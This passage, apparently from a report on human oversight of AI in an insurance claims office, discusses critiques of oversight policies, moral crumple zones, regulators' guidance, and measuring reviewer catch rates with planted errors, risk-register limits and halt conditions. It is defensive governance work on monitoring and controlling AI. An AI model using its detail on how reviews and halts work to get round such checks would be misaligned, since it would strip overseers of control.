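The current guidance is not final. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Ministers can make regulations that define when human involvement counts as meaningful, which could raise or lower the standard. The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services, requiring only that a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

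If the claims office stopped reviewing claims under £300, those payments would probably count as solely automated, however many it audited afterwards. UK law might still allow this if the office told customers and gave them a way to challenge the result. That would be more honest than keeping a reviewer to click "accept" just so the decisions don't count as automated.

### Green's case against oversight policies

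In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may override an algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that people often lack. Agencies can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial review. Freedom to override an algorithm helps little if officials cannot tell which outputs are wrong, and training or explanations do not reliably teach them to.

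Green's second objection is that these policies can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate algorithm on its own can point to the official who makes the final decision. This reassures the public and gives the agency less reason to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint from the economic researcher Johannes Walter: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

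Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

The paper analyses 41 policies and existing experiments, but it does not measure how many errors human overseers caught under those policies. Much of that research also predates today's language models. People do sometimes catch what a machine misses. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists found six cancers in examinations that the software had given low scores. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency with similar results could present them.

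### The case for keeping a person

One argument for human oversight depends little on how many errors routine review catches. People who have lost a benefit, a job or an insurance payment need to be able to put their case to a person who can change the decision. Appeals also avoid some of the weaknesses of routine review. Errors are probably more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions, and the person appealing can point to the disputed fact. For example, if a customer says the insurer agreed by email to start the cover earlier, the handler knows to look for that email.

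But an appeal helps only those who make one, and Cigna expected just 5% of people to appeal its automated denials. The person hearing the appeal may also be influenced by the original decision. An office could reduce that risk by asking someone new to the case to form an independent view first.

A second argument is that a person or company must be answerable, because an AI can't lose a licence, compensate a customer or explain itself to a parliamentary committee. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it doesn't require that person to review every case. A director can answer for 10,000 letters a month without reading any of them, if the director has the power to change how the office produces them.

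The third argument concerns unusual cases. Margondai and colleagues list genuinely novel problems as one area where people still have an advantage over AI, but add that this advantage has been shrinking. Their evidence comes largely from 2025 and earlier, and models have since become much more capable. People's ability to gather information may be a more lasting advantage. A handler can phone the plumber or visit the house, though an office could eventually let its AI do the same. This ability helps only if the unusual claim reaches the handler, and an AI that treats the claim as routine will not send it on.

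All three arguments support giving people a role, but none shows that a routine review catches errors. An office that wants to rely on its review to catch them still has to measure whether it does.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can protect the system in a similar way by taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what it did.

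One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators misread the situation and made it worse. They received much of the blame, though the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

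A reviewer in the claims office is in a similar position when an AI summary leaves out the plumber's remark and the manager allows four minutes a letter. The reviewer is easy to identify from the signature, but there is no record of who set the time limit. The ICO's request for a record of human involvement could make this worse if the office records only who approved the letter. The office should also record how many letters the reviewer had that day, how much time they had and what the AI showed them.

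Sometimes the person closest to the failure deserves blame. The Georgia prosecutor who submitted invented cases could have looked them up, and checking citations was part of her job. Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person in the same circumstances would probably have made the same mistake. Planted errors can help answer this. If reviewers catch only 20% of omissions like the plumber's remark, four out of five reviewers would have missed it too, and disciplining the one who signed would not fix the cause.

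### Supervisors that already ask for evidence

Some supervisors ask for part of the evidence an office would need. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to track and analyse how well staff did when they overrode a model. If the overrides consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed revision. This guidance asked banks to compare human judgment with results, which few oversight rules do. But it covered only cases where staff overrode the model, so it could not reveal the wrong outputs they had accepted.

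In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of certain medical devices test whether users could perform critical tasks safely. It suggested testing at least 15 people from each group of users in realistic conditions. This is close to the AI maker's duty in the first row of the responsibility table. But with a sample this small, up to 18% of users could still fail even if all 15 succeeded. A test before sale also can't show how carefully people will check after a year of correct answers from an AI.

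Under data protection guidance from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, organisations should analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, flag routine agreement, and be able to stop the processing. The claims office would then know how often its reviewers override the AI and have a reason to investigate, but it would not know what share of the AI's errors they catch.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), published an opinion on AI that covers record-keeping and human oversight. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* explains that the opinion gives national supervisors guidance on applying existing insurance law. Investment Officer reports that EIOPA calls for clearly divided oversight roles and that claims management is among the uses that need scrutiny. A supervisor could test an insurer's oversight by asking which errors it planted in its last round of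 checks, how many were caught and what it changed as a result.

### An owner and a measured risk

The claims office can start by naming an owner for each judgment point on its map. The owner must have the authority to change staffing, change how the office uses the AI, and pause it. A reviewer doesn't have this authority. A manager does, but one whose bonus depends on the number of finished claims has a reason not to use it. Judgment points where nobody now makes the decision also need owners, because somebody has to know whether losing the human decision matters.

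The owner then enters the risk in the company's risk register, which lists what could go wrong and what the company does about it. An entry is more useful if it includes the test results, but many would list only "human review" as the control.

| Risk: wrong AI-drafted letters reach customers | |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of household claims |
| Control | A reviewer compares each letter with the file |
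| Catch rate before the AI | 80% |
| Latest catch rate | 60% (30 of 50 planted errors; 95% interval 46% to 72%) |
| Estimated escaped errors | 27 a month (16 to 47) |
| Limit set by the board | 40 a month |
| Who can halt the AI | The owner or the head of internal audit |

The limit is on escaped errors because a falling catch rate may matter little if the AI makes far fewer mistakes. The board has chosen a limit of 40 a month, the number that escaped before the office bought the AI. If reviewers find 40 real errors a month, the estimated number of escaped errors reaches the limit when they catch 25 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 50%.

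If the true catch rate were 60%, halting at 25 or fewer catches would cause a false alarm about 10% of the time. If the rate were 40%, so that 60 errors escaped each month, the test would trigger a halt about 94% of the time. The table also shows a harder case, in which the best estimate is below the limit but the upper end of the range is above it. The board should decide in advance which of the two to use. For wrong refusals, where customers bear the harm, it would be reasonable to use the upper end.

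The office can keep paying claims while it halts the AI. It could first return refusals to handlers working without AI and let the tool continue with small payments. This requires enough skilled handlers, so the office should rehearse a halt for a few days each year.

The claims office also needs a condition for restarting, since a paused system can resume unchanged, as Robodebt did with its averaging rule. It could restart only after it has fixed the cause and reviewers have caught at least 35 errors in a new set of 50. If their true catch rate were still 60%, they would have about a one in ten chance of passing.

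### What the board should see

In a board report, "a person reviewed 100% of decisions" means only that reviewers signed every letter. The directors also need the catch rate, the estimated number of errors that got past review, the results of audits of unflagged claims, and a comparison of the reviewers' available hours with the hours the work requires. A quarterly report could combine three monthly tests, provided the AI and the work had not changed much. If reviewers caught 90 of 150 planted errors, the confidence interval for the catch rate would narrow to about 52% to 67%.

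The test team should send these results directly to the board or its audit committee rather than through the owner, who might prefer easier tests. Internal auditors can pick a few planted errors each quarter and check that they resemble real ones. The report should also list any month when the office skipped the tests, because managers are most tempted to cancel them in busy months, when reviewers are also most likely to miss errors.
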